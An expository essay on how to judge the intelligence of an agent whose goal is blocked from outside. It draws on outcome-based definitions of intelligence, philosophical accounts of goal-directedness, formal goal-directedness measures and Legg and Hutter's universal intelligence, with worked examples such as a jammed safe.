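# Judging the Intelligence of Agents Whose Goals Are Blocked

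## Intelligence defined by results, and how results can be blocked

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens, many of which say, roughly, that an intelligent being is one that can achieve its goals. These outcome-based definitions measure intelligence by an agent's results and leave aside how the agent works inside. But results depend on the world as well as on the agent. A man who fails to open a door may have misunderstood the handle, or somebody may have bolted the door from the other side. A goal is blocked when something outside the agent prevents the agent from reaching it or makes it much harder to reach. Judging an agent with a blocked goal requires both well-worded definitions and evidence. Decision theory (the study of rational choice), game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and the philosophy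 of action are all relevant.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a crow or a chess program. The environment is everything outside the agent, including other agents, that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that shows how well the agent's goal is being met. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.

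This vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that trains programs by reward. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) borrow it in *Universal Intelligence* because not every agent can be told its task. An examiner can explain a task in words to a person but not to a dog, so dog trainers give treats for the right behaviour and let the dog work out what earns them. Legg and Hutter treat every agent this way. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward, so a full description of the environment also describes the goal.

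Their example is a guessing game with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses how many heads will show, and a right guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. So the best policy is to guess "one" every round, unless a run of odd results suggests that the coins are biased. That policy still loses half its rounds, so a lost round isn't evidence of a bad choice, even when nobody is interfering.

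### Four definitions

The American psychologist Witmer (1922), in *Intelligence?*, called intelligence the ability to solve a new problem and wanted to measure it by "the successful outcome of performance" rather than by conventional standards. Taken alone, that phrase plainly states the outcome-based view, but Witmer's method also considered the odds of success and how the performer worked. His clinic used a formboard, a puzzle in which a child fits eleven blocks into their places. No two-year-old had ever passed, but about a quarter of three-year-olds did, as did no more than half of four-year-olds and nearly all six-year-olds. Witmer used these pass rates as the odds. He saw success against adverse odds as intelligence and failure despite favourable odds as stupidity. To diagnose someone as intelligent was to predict that they would succeed in a large number of performances where failure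 was more likely. He also told examiners to watch the performer at work and note which errors they made and corrected.

For Witmer, a single failure therefore shows little about a person's intelligence, and failure against long odds hardly counts against anyone. But he bases the odds on how many people pass, and that count alone cannot distinguish a problem that is too hard for the group from one that has no solution. The pass rate is zero for two-year-olds on the formboard, and it would also be zero for a puzzle with a missing block.

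John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and wrote that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "ability" allows for an agent that could achieve a goal but sometimes does not. "Computational" seems to exclude whatever else success requires, such as strong arms or money, so someone who plans well but is too weak to lift a stone still gets credit for the plan. McCarthy did not explain how to separate the computational part from the rest, and he conceded that nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

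McCarthy had been even more guarded in his 1983 note *Defining intelligence*, which the SAILDART archive preserves. He described an intelligent entity as "good at" understanding the situation in which it has to act and "good at" deciding what to do given its goals. Successful action may demonstrate this understanding, he wrote, but "isn't identical with it". Understanding involves drawing appropriate inferences from what one believes. He doubted that an operational definition, one that equates a thing with the procedure for measuring it, could work here, and observed that physicists do not attempt one for the charmed quark. He expected the concepts around intelligence to connect with behaviour only as a group.

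The 1983 note and a strict outcome-based definition lead to different judgments when something blocks the agent. In the note, success is evidence of understanding, so bolting a door in front of someone removes some of the evidence without changing what the person understands. Under the strict definition, intelligence consists in success, so bolting the door makes the person less intelligent, which few people would accept. Most defenders of outcome-based definitions try to avoid that result, usually by referring to an ability to succeed or by counting many attempts.

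In *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg (2005) defines successful intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals within one's society and culture. People do this by making the most of their strengths and making up for their weaknesses, through a mixture of analytical, creative and practical abilities. Sternberg looks for "skills and dispositions", which a person can have without having achieved any result, but he also expects a person to have moved a substantial distance towards the goal. *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2019) loosens the wording to the ability to formulate goals, strive for them "and, to the extent possible, achieve" them. On the natural reading, someone who got as far as circumstances allowed meets this definition, though a judge must then find out what was possible.

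In Sternberg's definition, unlike the others, intelligent people adapt to their environment, shape it to suit themselves, or select a different one. When adapting and shaping have both failed, leaving may be sensible. Giving up a goal in one place can therefore count in a person's favour, but this doesn't help an agent that cannot leave.

Legg and Hutter based their definition on what earlier definitions share. They propose that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range matters because their agent does not know in advance which environment it will meet, and has to learn. They turn this definition into a formula, called universal intelligence, that combines an agent's expected reward in all computable environments. They describe intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but do not require any particular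 one.

Small differences in wording among results-based definitions of intelligence change how they judge an agent whose goal is blocked. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) contains some seventy definitions, including J. A. Horst's, which defines "performance intelligence" as a system's successful, goal-achieving performance in a complicated environment. Under this definition, a system that fails has no performance intelligence on that occasion. J. S. Albus counts an action as appropriate if it increases the probability of success, so a sound plan can still be appropriate when it fails. But when an agent tries to get through a bolted door, no action increases its chance of success. Its attempts can then count as appropriate only if the relevant probability is the one the agent could reasonably estimate from its side of the door.

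### Why define intelligence by results

Despite these difficulties, defining intelligence by results is appealing, partly because the definition can apply to any kind of agent. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy said he related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them. IQ scores can't be applied this broadly, because they rank a person against other people. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) similarly argues that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing for people and AI systems. A definition that relies on a word like "memory" fails this test, because memory in a computer differs from memory in a person. Achieving a goal seems easier to compare between the two. However, Chen's preferred definition doesn't rely on results alone, but combines the ability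 to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

Observers can also see results. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal, or no wish to act on its surroundings, might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) makes a similar point from an engineering perspective: judging outward behaviour gives evaluators an objective method and lets them avoid unsettled questions about the mind. Molina argues that calling a system intelligent because it contains AI methods is circular, since those methods were named for the intelligent behaviour they were supposed to produce. It also applies the label without checking whether the system solves anything.

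The greatest convenience of an outcome-based definition is probably that it needs no theory of the agent's inner workings. Legg and Hutter's agent can be an algorithm or a person pushing buttons. But very different processes can get the same score. McCarthy pointed out that chess programs had reached grandmaster level with only some of a human player's intellectual mechanisms, by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding. Whether that difference matters depends on the purpose of calling something intelligent.

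Not everyone defines intelligence mainly by results. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as adaptation by a system with too little knowledge and too few resources. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of this but suggests that task success play a "slightly larger role", partly because people already use the word "intelligence" that way when they speak of animals and human experts.

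Success also has to be measured, and a poorly chosen measure gives absurd rankings. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the measure were survival or number of offspring. Molina finds no general criterion either, because what counts as success changes with the task. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* treats the usual measures for people, income and professional standing, as cultural conventions that would miss someone whose aim in life was to help others and who did so on a small salary. An evaluator therefore has to specify whose goal is meant before calling it blocked.

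### Five ways to block a goal

"Blocked" covers several situations that have little in common except the failure at the end.

Sometimes an agent's policy picks the right action but the agent cannot carry it out. For example, a woman playing chess online sees the winning move, but her connection drops and her clock runs out before she can send it. Chen's comparison of people with machines avoids much of this problem by considering only AI systems with senses and powers of movement comparable to a human's, so that the lack of a body is not mistaken for a lack of intelligence.

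In other cases the agent can act freely, but no action would help. If fog closes an airport for the night, a traveller who wants to fly home that evening can rebook, plead with the staff or sit down and read, but she will stay on the ground regardless. Legg and Hutter describe the opposite case, a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. Every policy is then trivially optimal, including doing nothing. The same is true if the reward is always zero, so good and bad agents score equally in both environments.

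An opponent is different because they respond to what the agent does. A tennis player may hit a serve that would beat most people, only to find the receiver already standing in the right place, having noticed where such serves tend to go. Another serve might have won the point. But the better the receiver predicts the server, the less useful it is to ask which serve would have been best, because the receiver would have moved for that one too.

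A trap or bad luck can make a choice fail even when it was sound given everything the agent knew. A driver takes the motorway, which is almost always faster, and gets stuck for three hours behind an overturned lorry, while a neighbour who takes the back road out of habit gets home for dinner. The back road would have worked, but the driver had no reason to choose it. In *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* (2018), Sternberg retells an old tale about a similar failure. A servant in Baghdad sees Death give him a strange look and flees to Samarra. Death was only surprised to see him in Baghdad, because their appointment was for the next day in Samarra. Sternberg uses the tale as a warning to whole societies, but the servant's own case is also hard to judge, because he noticed a sign of danger and acted on it promptly, yet fled to the place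 where Death expected to meet him.

Finally, someone may reward or punish agents for what they are rather than what they do. A landlord might reject an applicant because of her surname, whatever she wrote in her letter. This case fits poorly into Legg and Hutter's formal scheme, in which the next observation and reward depend only on what the agent has done and received so far, not on what the agent is.

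### The safe

In an invented example, a safe has a four-digit code, so there are 10,000 possible codes, and the lock allows ten tries. A clue beside the safe rules out all but ten of the codes. Agent A works through the clue and tries the ten that remain, so it always opens the safe. Agent B ignores the clue and tries ten different codes at random, so its chance of opening the safe is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

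Each try is an action. The observations are the clue and the sight of the door staying shut after a wrong code. The reward is 1 if the safe opens within ten tries and 0 otherwise, so A's expected reward is 1 and B's is 0.001. This thousandfold gap reflects a real difference between the agents, since only A used the information in front of it. Here the outcome-based view and common sense agree that A is more intelligent.

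Now suppose that a guard has jammed the bolt before either agent arrives, and that the damage does not show. The guard does nothing further, so the agents face no live opponent, only a safe that no code will open. A enters its ten carefully chosen codes and B enters ten at random. Both get a reward of 0. Someone who hears only that the safe stayed shut cannot tell which agent used the clue.

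## Pursuing a goal without reaching it

A paperweight on top of the jammed safe would get a reward of 0, the same as agents A and B. But nobody would say it had failed, because it was never trying to open anything. Before judging how intelligently a blocked agent pursued its goal, an observer needs grounds for saying it had one. The usual grounds, that the agent tends to reach the goal, are missing when the goal is blocked.

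### Romeo and the iron filings

The American psychologist William James (1918) looked for such grounds in how things respond to obstacles. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, he compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo walking to Juliet. When nothing is in the way, both move in a straight line, and an observer could attribute love to the filings too. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever, although they could get closer by going round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way to her. Romeo can keep changing his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings' path is fixed and leads to the magnet only by accident. James's criterion of mind was therefore whether a creature pursues future ends and chooses means to them.

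On this view, an obstacle reveals a goal that smooth progress would hide. Romeo does reach Juliet, though, so his case doesn't settle what to say about a wall he couldn't get round. James's other example comes closer to that case. Air bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay lodged under its base, though moving a short way down to the rim would free them. A frog in the same place also swims straight up at first, but then explores restlessly until it finds the rim. The frog differs from the bubbles as soon as it starts searching, before it gets out. If somebody sealed the rim, the frog would drown, but its search would still be evidence that it wanted air.

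James reports an experiment of this kind by the physiologist Goltz, who removed the cerebral hemispheres from frogs and put them in water under a glass bell. A frog would rise, meet the glass, and often swim back down and out under the rim. Goltz concluded that the hemispheres are not the only seat of a frog's intellect. But James does not say how many frogs Goltz tested, how many escaped or how long they took, so nobody can compare them with a swimmer that changes direction at random, which would also find the rim eventually. And since the rim was open, the experiment can't show how long a frog would keep searching if there were no way out.

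Physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, which wiped it off with its right foot. When they cut off that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere machine would not do this, just as pulling one trigger of a double-barrelled gun does not fire the other barrel. James left open whether their conclusion followed. In his next chapter he describes frogs with only a spinal cord, whose wiping movements are so regular that they resemble a jumping jack's. Switching to another means when the usual one fails is therefore good evidence that behaviour is directed at an end, but weaker evidence of a mind that is aware of that end.

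### Steering by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose without mentioning minds. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as heading for a final condition, in which the behaving thing has a definite relation in time or place to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

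Purposeful behaviour usually works by negative feedback. A torpedo or an animal uses signals from the goal to detect how large its remaining error is and correct its movement. Some behaviour is too quick for this. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the strike once it has begun, but Rosenblueth and colleagues still class the strike as purposeful.

Rosenblueth and colleagues allow that an agent can have a goal and fail to reach it. They describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too sharply and overshoots again, swinging wider each time until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. Both still have a goal, because signals from the goal guided them throughout. By the same reasoning,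 a torpedo caught in a net is still pursuing a ship if its rudder keeps turning as the ship moves.

The lock on the safe gives much less informative feedback. The door stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all four, so neither agent can work toward the right code gradually. Agent A is more like the snake, since it gets nearly all its useful information before it acts.

### The empty mousehole

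A torpedo is guided by signals from a ship, but an animal may be pursuing something that isn't there. Suppose a cat crouches at an empty mousehole. There is no mouse for it to reach or get signals from, yet most people would say the cat is trying to catch one. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this example to argue against theories that identify goals from behaviour, and Tugby (2024) sets out the argument in *The property of goal-directedness*. The cat's failure also makes its goal hard to identify. If a mouse came out and the cat caught it, an observer could name the goal, but while nothing comes out, the cat could equally be waiting for a bird.

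Ernest Nagel and other philosophers of science held that goal-directedness consists of two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. In Tugby's wording, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it makes changes to stay on course when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. A falcon that misses its prey one morning still counts as hunting, because observers have seen falcons catch prey in these ways before.

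These features less clearly cover an agent that has no way around its obstacle. Taken literally, plasticity excludes an agent that never achieves the outcome. Persistence can include such an agent, because it concerns only disturbances within a certain range. Romeo cannot escape a sealed cell, but he is still persistent if he gets past every wall that anyone could get past. An agent that has only ever been in sealed cells remains a problem, because none of its adjustments has ever worked and observers have no record of success to judge it by. Another philosopher, Nissen, complained that such theories ignore "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached".

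The obvious fix is to ask what the agent would do in other circumstances. On this view, the cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one that appeared, chasing it if necessary. Tugby considers this the most promising way to reduce goals to behaviour, but he doubts that it works. Philosophers have tried the same analysis on dispositions, such as fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking. Tugby shows that the known counterexamples to that analysis also apply to goals.

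Suppose the cat's owner would bring out some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would go for the salmon and not catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Nissen imagined someone who really wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock. A defender can deal with both cases by requiring the agent to keep the relevant psychological and physical properties long enough to act. But outside interference can also block an agent without changing it. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to start a chain reaction, and boron rods prevent the reaction without changing that disposition. Likewise, the jammed bolt keeps the safe shut without changing agent A.

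The repair can also lead us to credit an agent with goals it isn't pursuing. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if somebody put one down, but that doesn't mean it was crouching at the mousehole for cream.

The philosopher Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacle is present. Tugby objects that nobody could list every possible obstacle. And if "obstacle" just means whatever would prevent the outcome, the condition makes the test trivial, because the outcome will always happen unless something stops it. This objection to a general definition seems right, but it matters less when judging a particular case. A locksmith can identify the bent bolt without defining obstacles in general, and can ask what agent A would do with a sound one.

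Agent B raises a different problem. Even with a sound bolt, B would fail 999 times in 1,000. If the test is whether the agent would succeed, B does not have the goal of opening the safe, yet B is surely trying to open it, though badly. This test confuses having a goal with being good at reaching it. Testing whether the agent would *pursue* the goal avoids this confusion, but the definition was supposed to explain pursuit.

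Tugby therefore considers whether goal-directedness is a real property of a system, perhaps a kind of power, which explains what the system would do in other circumstances. A blocked agent could then have a goal in the full sense. An observer would still have to discover the goal from the agent's behaviour or internal workings.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, put obstacles in front of a row of numbers that sorts itself. Following James, they treat intelligence as competence in meeting goals despite barriers, and they use "goal" for any target state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges. An ordinary sorting program moves all the numbers with one central procedure, but here each number, which they call a cell, follows its own rule. In the version based on bubble sort, a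 cell swaps places with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger than that one.

Zhang and colleagues first compared the self-sorting rows with ordinary programs on rows of 100 numbers. Counting swaps alone, they found no significant difference in efficiency for bubble sort (p = 0.47) or insertion sort, another standard method (p = 0.24). Some of the rows contain "frozen" cells, which stand for damaged tissue. A movable frozen cell starts no swaps but can be moved by other cells, while an immovable one stays where it is. They report that the self-sorting rows sorted more reliably than the ordinary programs when some cells were frozen. The rows also sometimes became less orderly for a while before improving, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification and interpret as a way to get around a frozen cell.

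Delayed gratification is measured using the percentage of cells that are in the right order relative to the cell before them, with the first cell always counted as in order. When this percentage falls and then rises, the score is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall. But even a short row with no frozen cells can have a positive score. For example, in the row 3, 5, 2, 4, only the 2 is out of order, so the percentage is 75%. Swapping the 5 and the 2 gives 3, 2, 5, 4 and lowers it to 50%. Two more swaps give 2, 3, 4, 5 and raise it to 100%. The fall is 25 points and the rise is 50, so the score is 1, although nothing was in the way and the rule allowed no other first move. A fall followed by a rise is therefore not enough to show a detour. It is more useful to compare rows with and without frozen cells. Even if their scores clearly differed, each cell would still only be comparing numbers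 and swapping.

In the bubble-sort version, an immovable cell also blocks the way completely, because cells can move only by swapping with a neighbour. Suppose the row is 5, 1, 3, 2, 4 and the 3 is immovable. The numbers on each side of the 3 sort themselves, leaving 1, 5, 3, 2, 4. The 5 belongs at the far right and would swap with the 3 under its rule, but the 3 can't move, so the 5 is stuck like the filings behind the card. An observer who knows the rule can still tell what order the row was heading for. On Zhang and colleagues' minimal definition, that order is the row's goal, since such rows can reach it when no cell is immovable. James would presumably disagree, because the 5 has no other means to try.

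### Changing what actions do

An experimenter can change what an agent's actions lead to and see whether the agent responds, instead of waiting for an obstacle to turn up. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

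Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, choosing left gets it with probability 0.7 and choosing right with probability 0.3. A mouse that learns of the change passes the test if it starts choosing left and fails if it keeps choosing right, however much cheese it got before.

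This definition works well for an agent that can't improve its chances of reaching its goal. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides left or right with equal probability whatever it chooses. Both choices now get it the cheese half the time, so we would learn nothing about what it wants from watching it on this ice. But it can still be an agent, because the definition also covers what it would do on rougher ice.

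The agent does have to find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues accept that this excludes some familiar candidates. If an engineer altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent on its own. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues treat the process of training a program by reward as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes.

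The choice of change matters too. Suppose a locksmith rewires the safe's keypad so that codes must be entered backwards, and tells both agents. A would reverse its codes. B's random codes would be just as random in reverse, so its entries would not show whether it had responded. Moving the keypad across the room would test B better. If B follows it, B is apparently trying to open the safe, however badly it chooses its codes.

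### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, shows how much a supposed goal helps. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)

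To calculate the score, an observer picks a possible goal and works out which levels of expected success an agent could have. For each level, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that much success. This gives a prediction for every degree of competence, so even a clumsy agent can count as having the goal. The observer chooses the prediction that best fits the agent's behavior. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the agent's actual choices, minus the same average for a purely random guess.

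For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse a probability of 0.8 of moving towards the cheese, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin-flip guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark cases where the mouse avoids the cheese.

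MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent that cannot influence its goal scores exactly 0, however it behaves. If no action affects the goal, every policy has the same expected success. The most random policy with that level of success is to choose completely at random. The observer's only available prediction is therefore a random guess, so it cannot do better than random guessing.

The mouse that always runs towards the cheese may behave just as before if someone puts glass in the way, but its score for getting the cheese drops from 0.69 to 0. The same happens with the safe, counting only the first code each agent enters. If the bolt works, the best prediction for A is a random choice among the ten codes that fit the clue. This gives A's choice a probability of 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a random guess, so A scores ln 1,000, or about 6.9. B chooses its code at random and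 scores 0. If the bolt is jammed, both agents score 0.

This score doesn't mean that A has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure shows what evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness". For example, B scores 0 with a sound bolt. It chooses codes at random, but its decision to stand there entering them probably isn't random.

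An observer can also recover A's score by picking a nearer target. With the bolt jammed, A can still control whether its code fits the clue. Measured against that target, A scores 6.9 again and B scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result that if an agent can affect its final goal only through some intermediate result, its score for the intermediate result is at least as high as its score for the final goal. Blocking the final goal can therefore reduce the agent's score for that goal to 0 while its score for the intermediate result stays high. But the nearer target raises Scheffler's problem with the cat again, because an agent that enters codes that fit the clue may want to open the safe or may just enjoy puzzles.

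Scores also depend on how hard the task is. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal on a simulated 4 by 10 grid while wind sometimes pushed it towards a cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal region in four steps and scored an optimal policy for each size. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They fell overall because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. An optimal agent can therefore get a low score on an easy task, or 0 on an impossible one.

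MacDermott and colleagues present their measure as an improvement on *Discovering Agents*, partly because it comes in degrees and a computer can calculate it. They also criticise the earlier method for depending on which parts of a model the modeller labels as mechanisms, a choice they consider arbitrary. But they concede that their own measure describes behaviour only in the situations the agent finds itself in. They suggest that studying the agent under deliberate changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate its true goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour. This seems the better approach for a blocked agent. A's score with a sound bolt is evidence of what A is trying to do with a jammed one, provided A cannot tell the difference and behaves the same way.

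*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It reports conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that methods that look for goals inside a system also have trouble determining what counts as one. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Biologists face a similar dispute. *Goal attributions in biology* asks whether statements about organisms' goals are literally true and, if not, whether they reflect a human bias or are a useful aid to research.

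The example of the glass in front of the cheese partly supports the doubters, since the same run scores 0 if the observer's target is getting the cheese and 0.69 if it is being on the same side as the cheese. But observers who agree on the target and the environment will calculate the same score. Observers who disagree about whether agent A was trying to open the safe can repair the bolt and watch what A does next.

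## Averaging an agent's success over many environments

If an observer repairs the bolt and agent A then opens the safe, A has one failure and one success. Neither result alone is a fair measure of A, but an average over many safes might be. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, so one jammed safe hardly affects it.

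### Expected reward in one environment

An agent usually collects many rewards over time, and a judge has to decide how to add them up. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The second spends 80 rounds trying things out, earning 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. But the second catches up at round 640 and leads after that, so which agent is better depends on when the judge stops counting.

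The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. But an agent that discounts at this rate plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever the planning distance, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the way rewards are spread over time depends on the environment.

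An agent's score in one environment, written V, is its expected total reward, which is the average over all possible chance outcomes. If agent B guesses the safe's code one afternoon, its V is still 0.001. Using the expected value therefore removes the effect of luck within a single environment, but not the bad luck of being in the wrong environment, since V is 0 for both agents when the bolt is jammed.

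### Why simple environments count for more

To deal with that second kind of luck, Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Games of chance qualify, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight.

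Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because adding 2 each time is a simpler rule.

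Kolmogorov complexity, written K, makes "simple" precise. The complexity of a string of digits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results could reproduce it. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes how it responds to an agent. These programs have to run on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

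An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one with a complexity of 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768. A perfect score in the second adds about as much to the total as an extra 0.001 in the first. The full definition multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

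π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore offer it as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" works out how some simple agents would rank. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. It would lose to a basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, usually takes that action, and picks at random 10% of the time. This program can't learn a game that rewards only switching between two actions,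 because it doesn't remember its last action, but a version with a longer memory can.

Neither version does well on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately. Climbing gives no reward, but it lets the agent slide down in the next round for a much larger one. A version that estimates the next two rewards instead of one will climb. Each improvement raises the agent's universal intelligence, although the formula has no term for memory or planning.

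Legg and Hutter (2006) point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an intelligent agent may not be the best possible agent in any specific environment, especially before it has had time to learn. For example, Deep Blue would beat a good general learner at chess, but the learner could still have a high total across environments.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

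### The twenty banknotes

Legg and Hutter use an example to explain why a single result can mislead. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each one in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note if she says yes, and the questioner keeps it if she says no. By the thirteenth round an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A very dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

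Legg and Hutter consider "yes" the most intelligent answer given what the player knows, and they attribute the dim player's survival to "dumb luck". They conclude that an intelligent agent doesn't have to succeed "in any given situation", but should take the actions most likely to lead to success.

An agent's score still depends on its results, because the formula contains only rewards and weights and has no term for how sensible a choice was. Sensible choices earn a high score because they tend to work across all the situations in which an agent might face the same evidence.

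Suppose, for instance, that some questioners are armed and others are honest, and that players value their lives at $10 million. A player who always says yes gets $200 from an honest questioner, but an armed one gives her $120 and shoots her dead. A player who always says no gets nothing from either and always survives. Always saying yes is better on average as long as fewer than about 1 in 50,000 questioners are armed. In that case, a player who dies has still followed the better policy, as shown by what happens to everyone else who follows it.

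In universal intelligence, weights replace the proportion of armed questioners. A program for an armed questioner must include the rule about round 13 as well as the rule about handing over notes, so it is longer and has less weight. Another program of about the same length describes a questioner who shoots anyone who says *no* in round 13. The effects of these two traps roughly cancel out, so which policy scores higher depends mainly on the simple pattern of payments.

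If every environment had the same weight, all of an agent's advantages would cancel in this way. That is roughly the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other when we average equally over all possible problems. Some critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible, but Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply because their weights are unequal.

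Since only results count, Legg and Hutter accept the odd consequence that a gigantic lookup table of prepared answers would be intelligent if it scored well over enough environments. They say they "simply do not care" whether an agent gets its results efficiently. Bad luck doesn't lower an agent's score under their measure, but good reasoning raises the score only if it improves the expected result in at least one environment.

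### When some of the safes are jammed

The same kind of averaging can distinguish the two safe-openers. Suppose the agents face many safes, and a guard has jammed a randomly chosen share q of them. A's average reward falls from 1 to 1 − q, and B's falls from 0.001 to 0.001 × (1 − q).

If the guard jams nine safes in ten, A averages 0.1 and B averages 0.0001. The gap shrinks from 0.999 to 0.0999, but A still does a thousand times as well as B. Random jamming multiplies both averages by the same number, so it can't change their order or ratio unless every safe is jammed. In that case both agents average 0, and the averages no longer distinguish them.

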